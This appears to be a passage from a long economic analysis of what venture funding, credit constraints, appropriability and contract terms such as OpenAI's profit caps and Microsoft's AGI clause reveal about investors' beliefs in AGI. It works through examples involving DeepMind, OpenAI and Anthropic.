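An observer can apply the weighting function in reverse to estimate the chance of success behind a price. Buyers of the invented laboratory at $32 billion need a 2.3% chance of a $10 trillion prize to break even. If they weight chances as the students did, they will buy at a true chance of about 0.2%. With a $1 trillion prize, the break-even chance is 23%, and they will buy at a true chance of about 15%. The correction matters most for the least likely outcomes, such as the early arrival of AGI.

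The 0.2% figure is fragile. Tversky and Kahneman found that the function fitted well between 5% and 95%, so using it at 0.2% is a long extrapolation. They also found that the value people place on a gain rises slightly less than in proportion to its size. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 0.5%. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) uses a different function, which the psychologists Richard Gonzalez and George Wu estimated in 1999, and cautions that researchers had not measured the weighting of chances below 1%. With the median values from that work, the laboratory's 2.3% becomes about 0.04%.

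The correction also depends on what an observer wants to learn. The students knew that the chance was 1% and overpaid anyway. If investors do the same, the buyers of the laboratory may privately believe in a 0.2% chance, and it is a mistake to read 2.3% as their belief. Racetrack bettors aren't told the true chance and may believe that a longshot is more likely to win than it is. If investors are like these bettors, 2.3% accurately reflects their belief, but that belief is too high. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that their results fit either a mistaken belief or a liking for certain kinds of gamble.

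### Do professionals make the same mistake?

Inventors stake their own money on long odds, and they know far more about their projects than bettors know about horses. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Astebro, 2003) followed 1,091 inventions, of which only 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money and six earned returns above 1,400%. Someone who had funded all the inventions would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, which is more than a safe investment returns but less than the long-run return on risky securities or early-stage venture funds. An inventor usually holds only one or a few inventions, and so takes much more risk for that return.

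Some inventors also ignore bad news. Åstebro and colleagues describe 820 Canadian inventors who had paid for an expert assessment of their ideas. After the assessors advised them to stop, almost a third kept spending money and half kept spending time, with little or nothing to show for it. But the review concludes that the evidence can't separate overconfidence from a taste for risk or the pleasure of running one's own business, so an inventor's spending may reflect how much they enjoy inventing.

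Experience alone may not protect venture funds from longshot bias. They might be expected to be less prone to it because they spread their money over many companies, choose companies for a living and struggle to raise another fund if they lose too much. But in *Skewness seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014) offered lotteries to college students and mature executives, and both groups took more risk when a lottery had a small chance of a large prize. A general love of risk did not explain their choices.

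Funds' returns provide a more direct test. If the buyers of the invented laboratory paid for a 2.3% chance and got 0.2%, they would receive about a third of their money back after seven years. Venture funds as a group have done much better than that. In 2014 the finance researchers Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan reported that the average American venture fund beat public shares in the 1990s and trailed them in the following decade. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports that funds started in each year from 2017 to 2020 had earned at least 4.2% a year after fees. Shares in large American companies returned roughly 14% a year between the start of 2018 and the end of 2025, so funds from at least the weakest of those years did badly by comparison, though they did not lose money the way racetrack bettors do.

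These returns suggest a correction smaller than a factor of ten. If buyers of the laboratory hope for 20% a year but on average earn only 4.2%, the true chance of success is about 0.9%. If they earn 10%, it is about 1.2%. An observer who assumed 20% and inferred 2.3% would overestimate the chance by a factor of two or three.

The test has two weaknesses. Much of the recent return is unrealized, because the funds still hold the shares, and it is calculated from valuations that may be too high. The average also covers mostly companies that could succeed without a scientific breakthrough, such as software firms. Funds could be overpaying badly for the few companies that need one, and good returns on the rest would hide it.

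### Outcomes nobody has seen

People can also give small chances too little weight. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), which combines the results of many studies, reports that people distort small probabilities more when given the exact odds. It also cites research in which people who learned about a small risk over time kept underestimating it. Tversky and Kahneman told their students the odds, so their weighting function may not describe investors who judge from experience.

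People can easily conclude from experience that a rare event never happens. Suppose a venture partner has backed 100 companies, each with a 0.5% chance of an enormous success. There is a 61% chance that the partner has never seen one. Nobody has seen a company build AGI, and most venture firms that forecast at all look only three or four years ahead, so their forecasts may leave out that possibility.

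Leaving out a small chance of an extreme success can reverse a decision. Suppose the invented laboratory has a 30% chance of becoming an ordinary $500 billion success. With the same required return, wait and dilution as before, this chance alone justifies a valuation of about $21 billion, so the investor refuses to pay $32 billion. A further 1% chance of a $10 trillion success would add about $14 billion, which makes $32 billion a good price. The investor may never have considered that 1%, so the refusal does not show that they thought AGI practically impossible.

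## Credit constraints

Someone who thinks AGI is likely and wants to bet on it may still be unable to raise as much money as their beliefs would justify investing. Economists call this a credit constraint. The person who knows most about a new idea is often a researcher with modest savings, so the size of the bet depends on whether they can convince richer people who know less about it.

### Why outsiders hold back

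*The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) reviews why outside funding costs more than an inventor's own money. Inventors can usually judge better than investors whether a project will work. Investors who can't tell good projects from bad offer an average price for all of them, as buyers do with used cars that might be "lemons". The problem is worst for long research projects, which take years to show any result.

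Suppose ten laboratories look identical to investors. One has solved a hard problem, and its founders know that they have a 10% chance of building a $10 trillion company. The other nine each have a 0.1% chance. The average chance is 1.09%, so under the return, wait and dilution assumed earlier for the invented laboratory, investors would value each of the ten at about $15 billion. Someone who knew what the founders know would value the good one at about $140 billion. If its founders refuse to sell shares at a ninth of their worth, it raises nothing, and investors who realise that only the weak laboratories are left will value each of them at only $1.4 billion.

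Founders could explain their method to investors, but a rival with more money might then copy it. Hall and Lerner cite surveys of manufacturers in which copying an invention cost as much as 50% to 75% of what it cost to make the original. Founders therefore withhold the details that would be most convincing.

Borrowing to fund research is also hard. At least half of research spending usually goes on the wages of scientists and engineers, and much of what they learn leaves with them if they quit. A bank can sell a factory if the borrower fails, but it can't sell a researcher's half-finished idea. A loan also requires regular payments, which a laboratory without revenue can't make.

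Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new firms pay a high price for outside money and that venture capital only partly solves the problem. The evidence for large firms is mixed. Among American high-tech companies between 1990 and 2004, young ones did more research when they had more cash or could sell shares, while mature ones hardly responded. This doesn't prove that a lack of money held the young firms back, because a company may have plenty of cash when its prospects are good, and good prospects are also a reason to do more research. A better test would be to give extra money to some firms and not to other, similar ones.

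### What $150,000 changed

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, came close to that experiment by studying US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition before they knew how many grants a separate office would award. A typical competition had about ten applicants and one or two winners. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike, so Howell could attribute later differences between them to the grant.

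Winning a first grant, worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports an increase from 10% to 19% and finds that the share of firms earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%. A later report for the Department of Energy, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), estimates that winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had otherwise. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250%.

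*The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) reports that the grants had a larger effect on venture funding for young firms than for older ones, for hardware makers than for software makers, and when venture capital was scarce. The grants therefore helped most where money was probably hardest to find.

Investors had little reason to treat a grant as a seal of approval, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well. Howell concludes that the firms probably spent the money on prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test its equipment and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November.

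A second grant of up to $1 million did much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* (2022), Howell's summary of this research, reports that almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for it, disproportionately those that had already raised venture capital. Larger firms that won many grants seem to have used them in place of private money.

Before the grant, an observer could have correctly inferred that investors weren't convinced by these companies. But $150,000 of testing persuaded investors to back about one more firm in eleven, so the earlier refusals had reflected missing evidence as well as poor prospects. The grants went to energy companies whose devices could be tested cheaply. The same problem is much harder to solve for an AI laboratory that needs a billion dollars of computing to show that its method works.

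### The next investor may not come

After its first funding, a company usually has to raise more money. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) studies financing risk, the danger that later investors will not fund a company even though its prospects are as good as before.

The staged bet from the previous section shows the effect. A $1 million test reveals whether an idea with a 5% chance of success works, and if it does, another $20 million produces something worth $200 million. An ordinary project costs the same, has a 60% chance of working and would be worth $50 million. Funders can protect either project against a bad market by handing over the whole $21 million at the start, but then they can't stop after a failed test. The table gives the average profit in millions of dollars.

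| Chance that later investors don't appear | Longshot, test first | Longshot, all at the start | Ordinary project, test first | Ordinary project, all at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +8 | −11 | +17 | +9 |
| 50% | +3.5 | −11 | +8 | +9 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −11 | +0.8 | +9 |

Investors can pay for the ordinary project all at once and still expect a $9 million profit, so it is worth funding in any market. The longshot is worth funding only in stages, so it depends on someone paying for the second stage. If investors become 90% sure that nobody will, they should refuse to fund the first, even though they still think the idea has a 5% chance of working.

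In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, there is always enough money overall, but investors hold back because they expect others to, and this expectation can be self-fulfilling. A refusal to invest may therefore reflect only what an investor expects other investors to do, not what the investor believes about the technology. The same logic explains why very new technologies may need a "hot" market, with plenty of money and many deals, to get started.

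The evidence on hot markets comes from 14,667 American start-ups that got their first venture funding between 1980 and 2004. A draft paper, *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011), found that when 100 more start-ups got their first funding in a quarter, each one's chance of going public was 1.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 10%. But the start-ups that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents. The published version, *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), reports the same pattern and finds it especially strong for the most experienced investors, so inexperienced investors' mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

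Investors might back riskier companies in hot markets only because those markets coincide with exciting inventions. The draft tested this using the number of venture-backed companies that had gone public two to three years earlier. Those listings help venture firms raise new funds but should have little to do with which ideas are around later. The extra money still seemed to push investors towards riskier companies. One weakness is that the researchers could measure value only for companies that went public. If fewer companies go public, those that do may look better partly because they passed a harder test.

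If this is right, money may rush into strange AI projects only because investors have become more confident that somebody will pay for the next round, even if nobody has become more optimistic about AI.

### DeepMind's search for money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Many investors turned the company down when it had no product and no revenue. The blog post *why almost every investor passed on deepmind* (2026), by the angel investor Tremendous, describes these as good reasons to refuse.

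Hassabis looked for an investor who already believed in radical AI breakthroughs. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine 1843, reports that he spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference funded by the billionaire Peter Thiel, because he wanted a minute with Thiel. He also spent a year preparing what he would say, according to Business Insider, and settled on a remark about bishops and knights because Thiel loved chess. In December 2010, Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to a Blockworks newsletter.

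That deal valued the company at about $5 million. Under the assumptions used for the invented laboratory, a 1 in 280,000 chance of the company becoming worth $10 trillion would justify that price. Hassabis and Thiel presumably thought the odds were far better. The price was probably low because Hassabis had hardly any other offers and had to accept what Thiel would pay.

*Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The 1843 article describes Thiel as an even more fervent believer in AGI than Hassabis, so it would have been badly wrong to read his refusal as doubt about AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did invest in the next two rounds through an investment fund and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in a comment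 on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked fundraising and money was getting tight. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $650 million after a bidding war that also involved Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. The price was about 130 times DeepMind's 2010 valuation. DeepMind had made progress by then, including a program that taught itself to play Atari games, but it had also found bidders who could pay hundreds of millions of dollars from their own or their companies' funds. The sale gave DeepMind a cash-rich parent, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack, as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) points out.

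### OpenAI's missing billion

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. That figure was a misleading measure of their belief. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), a post OpenAI published after Musk sued it, reports that the lab received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly an eighth of the pledge. The post also reproduces a 2015 email in which Musk urged the founders to announce far more than $100 million so that they wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court, but this one shows that the announced figure was partly for publicity.

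The small sum is also a poor measure of belief. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, but as a non-profit OpenAI had no shares to sell. They discussed a for-profit company with Musk but couldn't agree with him on who would control it. Musk left in early 2018, saying that OpenAI had no chance of success and that he planned to build AGI at Tesla. That December he wrote to the remaining leaders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

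Musk withheld money from OpenAI while expecting AGI, much as an investor in the first section could refuse to fund Character.AI while expecting another company to win. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, with a cap on investors' profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so part of its return would come through its ordinary business. OpenAI's new legal form did as much to bring in the money as any change in opinion about AGI.

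### One year late

Anthropic's situation in February 2026 shows that even a very confident believer with access to billions may refuse to spend more. In the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work that people do. He put the chance of this within one to three years at about 50%. For within ten years, he gave 90% at one point and "99%, 95%" at another.

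Companies have to order data centres a year or two before they use them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that pace held, it would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of computing to start at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. Amodei said that if it did, even revenue of $800 billion would mean bankruptcy.

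| What happens to revenue | Yearly rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold each year | $1 trillion | None |
| Falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Grows fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Reaches $1 trillion a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Suppose a company can buy either $300 billion or $1 trillion of computing a year. If revenue arrives on time, the company will be worth $2 trillion with the smaller order and $3 trillion with the larger. If revenue is late, it will be worth $1.5 trillion with the smaller order and nothing with the larger. The larger order is the better bet only if the chance of revenue arriving on time is above 60%. Someone who is 80% sure that the technology will come on time, and 60% sure that customers will then pay for it quickly, puts that chance at 48% and chooses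 the smaller order. These figures are invented, but they show how someone who strongly expects AGI soon can turn down the larger order.

Patel objected that this caution made more sense for someone with longer timelines. People earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, and an actual country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for slow customers. The geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research to make themselves more useful. Patel would "happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute" to run one. Patel argued that even if Anthropic took the full three years, it should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029, and that its plans looked more like those of someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away.

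Amodei replied that the technology was more certain than its diffusion through the economy. Large companies have to get a new tool past their lawyers and security staff and then train thousands of employees to use it. New drugs have to go through trials and be manufactured, and covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Amodei thought trillions in revenue might follow the geniuses after one or two years, or at a stretch five, and found it hard to imagine that they wouldn't come before 2030. He also said the industry as a whole was building about as much as Patel wanted. It was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and growing threefold a year, so it might add 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year. When Patel pointed out that this was the whole industry, Amodei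 declined to give Anthropic's own numbers.

Patel's objection has some force. If AI could run whole businesses, its makers would depend much less on how fast other companies buy software, so a long delay before the revenue suggests that the "geniuses" have narrower abilities than the name implies. Amodei also had reasons to sound both confident and prudent, since Anthropic was raising money. But the objection doesn't show that he privately expected AGI later than he said, because the risk of bankruptcy was enough to justify his caution.

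That risk comes partly from a credit constraint. If lenders were as confident as Amodei, they would lend Anthropic enough to survive a delay in revenue, though the delay would still be expensive. Amodei assumes they wouldn't when he says "there's no hedge on earth" against the shortfall. Richer companies have more room for error. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone, while Anthropic had announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Amazon's retail and cloud businesses would keep earning money if AI revenue came late, so the difference between the two budgets is weak evidence of which company expects AGI sooner.

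### When money is easy

Later in 2026, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble more likely to spread.

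Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November securities filing. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the commitments equalled about 13 years of revenue at that level. If they were spread evenly over five years, they would come to $179 billion a year, which is far below the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had refused to buy but more than two and a half times the company's yearly revenue at that rate.

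Rising sales and willing suppliers could explain these much larger commitments even if Amodei's odds of AGI hadn't changed since February. Anthropic's revenue had grown 47% in a single quarter, and another quarter like that would take it to a yearly rate of about $100 billion, where Amodei's tenfold growth would have put it.

Easy credit makes funding weaker evidence of belief in radical breakthroughs. Someone who buys a bond from a large cloud company expects to be repaid out of its existing business, and needs no opinion about AGI. Easy credit also lowers the return investors demand. If buyers of the hypothetical laboratory valued at $32 billion would accept 5% a year instead of 20%, their break-even probability would fall from 2.3% to 0.9%.

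Circular deals inflate reported AI spending. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the investment and the purchase both count as AI spending. The reported total is then $20 billion, although no outside investor has judged the laboratory's chances.

Debt can also make a bad investment attractive to the company making it. Suppose a company puts $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of borrowed money into a data centre that has a 20% chance of being worth $30 billion and is otherwise worthless. The data centre costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion on average. But if it fails, the company loses only its $1 billion, and the lenders lose their $9 billion. If it succeeds, the company repays the loan and keeps $21 billion, ignoring interest. On average, the company gets back $4.2 billion for the $1 billion it put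 in.

Lenders who understood this project would refuse to lend or would charge much more interest. Lenders are more likely to agree when the financing is as opaque as the Bank of England described. If they do, the company's break-even probability is under 5%, while an observer who assumed it was risking its own $10 billion would calculate 33%.

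## Appropriability: who would keep the gains

Even someone with unlimited credit may refuse to invest in an invention they expect to succeed, because the people who pay for an invention usually get only part of the value it creates. Appropriability is the economists' term for the extent to which funders can keep that value, and the captured share is the fraction they keep. The calculations so far skipped this step by starting from what a successful laboratory would be worth to its shareholders, rather than what its AI would be worth to the world.

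### Why nobody may fund a sure thing

The classic argument comes from two economists who worked with RAND around 1960. One of them, Richard Nelson, pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that a firm doing basic research pays the whole cost, while other firms can use much of what it learns. He expected firms with many different products to do more of this research because they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result.

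Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why private firms spend too little on research. Research is risky, inventors can keep only part of its value, and knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so any price an inventor charges stops some people from using it. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, the finding benefits every manufacturer who uses the metal for that reason and any other inventor who decides to test related metals. Arrow thought a patent law that made all of them pay would have to be "unimaginably complex". Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay.

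Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are mostly used in other people's research. *Promoting Research and Development*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that James Watson and Francis Crick received a tiny fraction of the economic benefits of discovering the structure of DNA.

Even with perfect patents, inventors would not capture the full gain from the biggest inventions. Arrow imagined an industry whose firms sell at cost and an inventor who charges them a royalty for a cheaper method. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and customers buy 40 million units at that price and a million more for each dollar the price falls. An inventor who makes a smaller improvement, cutting the cost to $50, can charge a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60 and the inventor earns $400 million, which is the whole gain from the invention.

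Now suppose the invention cuts the cost of production to zero. The inventor earns the most by charging $50 a unit, which brings in $2.5 billion, and customers gain another $450 million from the lower price. If the invention cost $2.7 billion to develop, it would be worth more than it cost, but nobody seeking a profit would fund it. They would refuse even if they were certain it would work, so an observer would be wrong to take the refusal as a sign of doubt. Arrow concluded only tentatively from this model that there may be a "bias against major inventions".

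A company that already dominates its market has even less to gain. A monopolist making this product at the old cost would already earn $400 million, so the free method would add only $2.1 billion to its profits.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of the 1959 paper but thought both economists had been too quick to describe uncertainty with tidy probabilities. Researchers often had not even imagined the path a technology later took. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Someone who turned down such a project might not have had any estimate of its chances that an observer could infer.

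### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate of the share of an innovation's value that innovators keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) covers American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and compares productivity growth with profits above the normal return on investment. Those extra profits were small, so innovators could not have kept most of the value they created. Nordhaus estimated that they kept about 7% at first, and that competition then reduced their share by about 20% a year. Innovations stay useful as that share shrinks, so nearly all of their later value goes to other people. With future value discounted at 9% a year, these estimates imply that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total.

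The 2.2% figure is an average over many innovations, most of them minor. It leaves out the normal return on investment, so funders as a whole collected more than that.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the other side of the ratio, the total benefit from each dollar of research. The United States spends about 2.7% of its annual income on research and development, and income per person grows about 1.8% a year. If the research causes the growth, one year of research makes every later year 1.8% richer. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 36% of a year's income (1.8% divided by 0.05). Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives $13.30 of benefit for each dollar spent. Because the calculation uses spending and growth for the whole economy, it includes the cost of failed projects and cancels out gains that one firm makes at another's expense.

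The assumption that research causes all growth is a strong one, and Jones and Summers tried several corrections. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, each dollar spent on research brings $4.90. If new ideas are useful only with new machines and buildings, and the cost of those is counted too, each dollar brings about $4. Private funders who got back only their dollar plus interest would have kept about 7.5% of a $13.30 benefit or 25% of a $4 one.

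Other economists compare individual firms. One firm's research can help firms that work on similar technology and hurt firms that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and van Reenen (2013) separated these effects by measuring how far firms' patents and sales overlapped, and found that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They used differences in research tax credits to separate the effect of research from other reasons why firms do well. They estimated annual returns of 58% for society and 14% for the firm, so the firm kept about a quarter of the gains. The true share is probably lower, because studies like this largely miss benefits that arrive late or in distant fields, as Jones and Summers point out.

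Rivalry could lead firms to spend too much on research, because a laboratory that takes customers from a competitor earns money without creating much new value. Lucking and colleagues found that this effect was weaker than the benefits that research brings to other firms. But to an investor in one laboratory, revenue taken from a rival is as good as any other revenue. Investing heavily in a likely winner can therefore make sense even for someone who thinks AI will add little to the economy.

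Suppose the invented laboratory's success would create $100 trillion of value in total. The $10 trillion prize used earlier would then be the 10% that its shareholders keep. If they kept a much larger or smaller share, the break-even probability at the same $32 billion price would be very different.

| Basis for the captured share | Share kept | Value of the company | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
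| Lucking and colleagues | 24% | $24 trillion | 1.0% |
| Earlier assumption | 10% | $10 trillion | 2.3% |
| Jones and Summers, if funders only get their money back | 7.5% | $7.5 trillion | 3.1% |
| Nordhaus | 2.2% | $2.2 trillion | 10% |

If investors expect to keep only 2.2% of the gains, paying $32 billion implies that they see at least a 10% chance of success, not 2.3%. A refusal to invest is also weaker evidence of doubt, because an investor who saw a 9% chance of one of the most valuable inventions in history would be right to turn the laboratory down at that price.

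The total value is as uncertain as the share. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. Even if shareholders kept only 2.2% of the lower figure, the laboratory would be worth $27.5 trillion and its break-even probability would fall to about 0.8%. Mowshowitz also quotes a calculation that uses Korinek's assumptions to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, but he calls it "deeply silly", partly because extra profit matters less as profits grow.

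### Contracts that cap or cancel the prize

OpenAI's early investors agreed in advance to give up the largest possible returns. When it created its for-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It also warned that it might merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors then got little or nothing.

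With a cap on returns, an observer need not guess how large a prize investors imagined. Someone who wants 20% a year for seven years needs an average of $3.58 back for each dollar. If the cap is $100 per dollar, the chance of getting anything back must be at least 3.6%, however valuable the company becomes. With a 15-year wait, the chance must be at least 15%. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If it had risen that fast from the day of the investment, the minimum chance would have been 1% however long the wait.

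The cap also keeps belief in extreme outcomes from affecting the price, because investors earn nothing from any increase in the company's value after they reach their caps.

Mowshowitz cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps would have limited investors' profits to about $272 billion. By late 2025 OpenAI was reportedly considering a stock market listing at a $1 trillion valuation, so the caps would have limited investors' profits long before AGI. SoftBank made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the caps, and the restructuring went ahead in October 2025. SoftBank's condition doesn't show that it was betting on AGI, because an investor hoping for a very successful software company would have insisted on it too.

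OpenAI's operating agreement also advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the agreement for a vehicle that invested in OpenAI, warned members that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. These warnings are weak evidence of anyone's beliefs, because companies use them to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors who negotiate over profit caps want a return.

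Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were supposed to end with AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such systems, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would decide too early (Fortune, 2025).

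A high price for a licence that expires at AGI would suggest that the buyer did not expect AGI soon, the reverse of what a high price for an AI investment usually suggests. Suppose the licence brings in $10 billion a year for ten years unless AGI arrives first. Ignoring interest, it is worth $100 billion to someone who thinks AGI is impossible and $30 billion to someone who is sure AGI will arrive in three years. Microsoft also had a claim on OpenAI's profits, which AGI might have made much more valuable, so its total investment doesn't show whether it expected AGI soon.

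The clause may also have threatened Microsoft less than it seemed to. Willison cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could pay those investors in full.

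In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel had verified one. In April 2026 the companies removed the link between AGI and the payments, which now run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but have a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). The cap is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate of $97 billion for OpenAI's savings by 2030 compared with the old terms.

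The April deal is almost no evidence of when Microsoft expects AGI. Microsoft seems to have given up about $135 billion of payments that AGI could cancel, in return for at most $38 billion that AGI could not cancel. If an immediate declaration of AGI had been the only threat to the $135 billion, Microsoft must have thought that declaration at least 72% likely. But the $135 billion was only a forecast, and Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and gave up its exclusive licence. As a major shareholder, it also gets back part of whatever OpenAI saves.

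### Prizes nobody could collect

Some outcomes would make an investor's claim on AGI worthless regardless of the contract's terms. How those outcomes affect the claim's price depends on whether they would also destroy the investor's other savings.

If AI killed everyone, the laboratory's shares would be worthless, but so would every alternative investment. That possibility gives a selfish investor no reason to choose one investment over another, so it doesn't affect the price. Suppose one investor sees no risk of catastrophe and gives the invented laboratory a 2.3% chance of becoming a $10 trillion company. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that AI from some laboratory will kill everyone within seven years, and a 1.15% chance that this laboratory will become a $10 trillion company instead. Both break even at $32 billion, even though the second thinks transformative AI is more likely than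 not and the first may think it very unlikely.

General abundance could have a similar effect. If AI made almost everything cheap, a large fortune would buy little that other people didn't already have, and every investment would matter less. But if AI pushed down wages and enriched its owners, money could matter more to people without shares in AI companies. Someone who feared that outcome might buy shares as insurance, even if they expected to lose money on average.

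Nationalisation and special taxes affect prices differently, because they would take the laboratory's gains but not the investor's other savings. Suppose that half of the laboratory's successes end with a government taking it over for almost nothing. In another quarter, a tax takes 90% of the shareholders' gains, and in the last quarter they keep everything. An average success is then worth about $2.75 trillion to them instead of $10 trillion, and the break-even probability rises from 2.3% to 8.3%. An observer who ignored politics would underestimate the probability investors assign to success by a factor of more than three.

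Outsiders can only guess how much investors worry about this. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that AI investment is far below their economic model's optimum. Allowing for uncaptured value barely changes that result, so they suggest that fear of punitive taxes or regulation may be one reason for the gap.

### Who was keeping the gains in 2026

AI companies' customers were getting much of the benefit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

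Nordhaus estimated that innovators' share of the gains falls by 20% a year, which looks slow by comparison. Suppose a laboratory keeps 30% of a new model's value in the first year and its share halves every year after that. With the same 9% discount rate, it keeps under 5% of the model's total discounted value. Profits don't have to shrink as prices fall, though, because a laboratory whose costs fall as fast can keep the same margin and sell far more.

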